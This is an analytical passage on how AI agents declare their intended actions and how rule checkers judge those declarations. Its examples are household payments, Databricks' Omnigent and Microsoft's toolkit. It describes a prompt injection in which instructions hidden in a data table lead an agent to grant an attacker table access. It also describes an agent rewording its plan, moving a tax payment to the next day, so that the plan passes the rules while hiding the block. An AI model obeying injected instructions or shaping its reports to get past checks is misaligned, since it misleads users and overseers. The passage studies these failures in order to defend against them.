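The checker's verdict is useful only if the declaration comes from someone with the authority to make the plan. If a teenager in the household tells the agent to buy a $400 games console, the checker reports that the rules block the purchase because the shop isn't a listed payee. The household should ignore this finding, because nobody with a right to the money planned the purchase. Requiring people to sign in before declaring a plan would prevent this, but it would be less convenient, and the household would have to record who may declare plans on whose behalf.

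When the agent drafts the declaration, as some products now allow, it is less clear whose intent the declaration states. *Permission isn't purpose*, a post by Sinha and Zaharia on the blog of the data company Databricks, describes a tool called Omnigent. The user explains in plain language what a session is for, and the agent turns this into a policy that allows some tools, forbids others and requires approval for the rest. Once a person approves the policy, it takes effect and the agent can't remove or widen it.

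Their demonstration uses an agent that checks the quality of a table of customer data and posts a summary. The agent also has a tool for giving people access to tables, which it needs for other jobs. An attacker has hidden instructions in the table to give an outside "auditor" access. The agent follows them if no intent has been declared, but if one has, the gate refuses to grant the access, and the summary still goes out after a person approves it. This is one attack in a vendor's own demonstration, but it shows why Sinha and Zaharia don't let the running agent set its own intent, because the hidden instructions could have led it to declare a broader one. If a declaration included the attacker's step, a checker would wrongly report "blocked", and an administrator who trusted that finding might give the attacker access to the table.

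In Microsoft's toolkit, the agent itself declares the actions it plans to take, and a person or another program approves the list. By default, the software still permits actions that aren't on the list, so a proof that the declared plan complies is weak evidence of what the agent will do. In the tutorial's example, a payment agent declares that it will read a balance and transfer funds, then asks to delete an account. The software permits the deletion, lowers the agent's trust score by 50 points and records the event. A stricter setting refuses undeclared actions, and another also requires the agent to file a new declaration.

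Even an honest agent can adapt its declaration to the rules, and much faster than a person would. *Soteria* already has its agent rewrite a rejected plan until it passes or the attempts run out. If the household's agent knows about the $500 limit when it drafts the day's plan, it may write "Pay the accountant today and the tax office tomorrow". The plan passes the check, and the user approves it after seeing two familiar payments on a list of four items. If the tax bill was due today, the rules have blocked what the user wanted, and the declaration doesn't show this.

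Approval by the user is a weak remedy on its own, given how readily people approved requests in Yan's study. It would help to keep the user's original words and have the plan drafted by a model that hasn't seen the rules, as *Sapien* does with its policies. A solver could compare that draft with the agent's and prompt the user about the differences, such as the day of the tax payment. This requires a second draft, and a model that hasn't seen the rules will propose some plans that were never possible.

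For agents that run unattended, Sinha and Zaharia leave the intent to the agent's owner, who fixes it at design time. This protects the intent from attackers. But if the owner is a company and the plan belongs to its customer, the rules can pass a check against the owner's intent and still block everything the customer wants to do.

| The declaration should be | Failing case | Likely error | Remedy | Cost |
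|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | "Free up 8 GB" leaves out that only copies must survive. | usually false "not blocked" | Show the user a witness and its consequences. | a new search and a new question after every objection |
| sincere | The user invents a bill or hides a present. | either | Ask for evidence, such as an invoice. | privacy |
| settled | The user says "never" and approves the action later the same day. | either | Ask for firm, narrow decisions. | Some of them will stop actions that the user needs. |
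| current | A $300 garage bill arrives after the check. | either | Let declarations expire, or check again after a change. | more interruptions |
| consistent | The user wants to pay $320 out of $2,000 and keep $1,700. | usually false "blocked" | Search again with the rules removed. | one more run of the solver |
| made by someone entitled | A teenager orders a console, or the agent moves the tax payment to tomorrow. | false "blocked" for the console, false "not blocked" for the tax payment | Identify the speaker, and compare the agent's draft with an independent one. | signing in, and a second draft to review |
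| independent of the rules | The user has stopped asking for email. | false "not blocked" | Ask about plans from before or outside the rules. | guesswork about people's wishes, and some monitoring |
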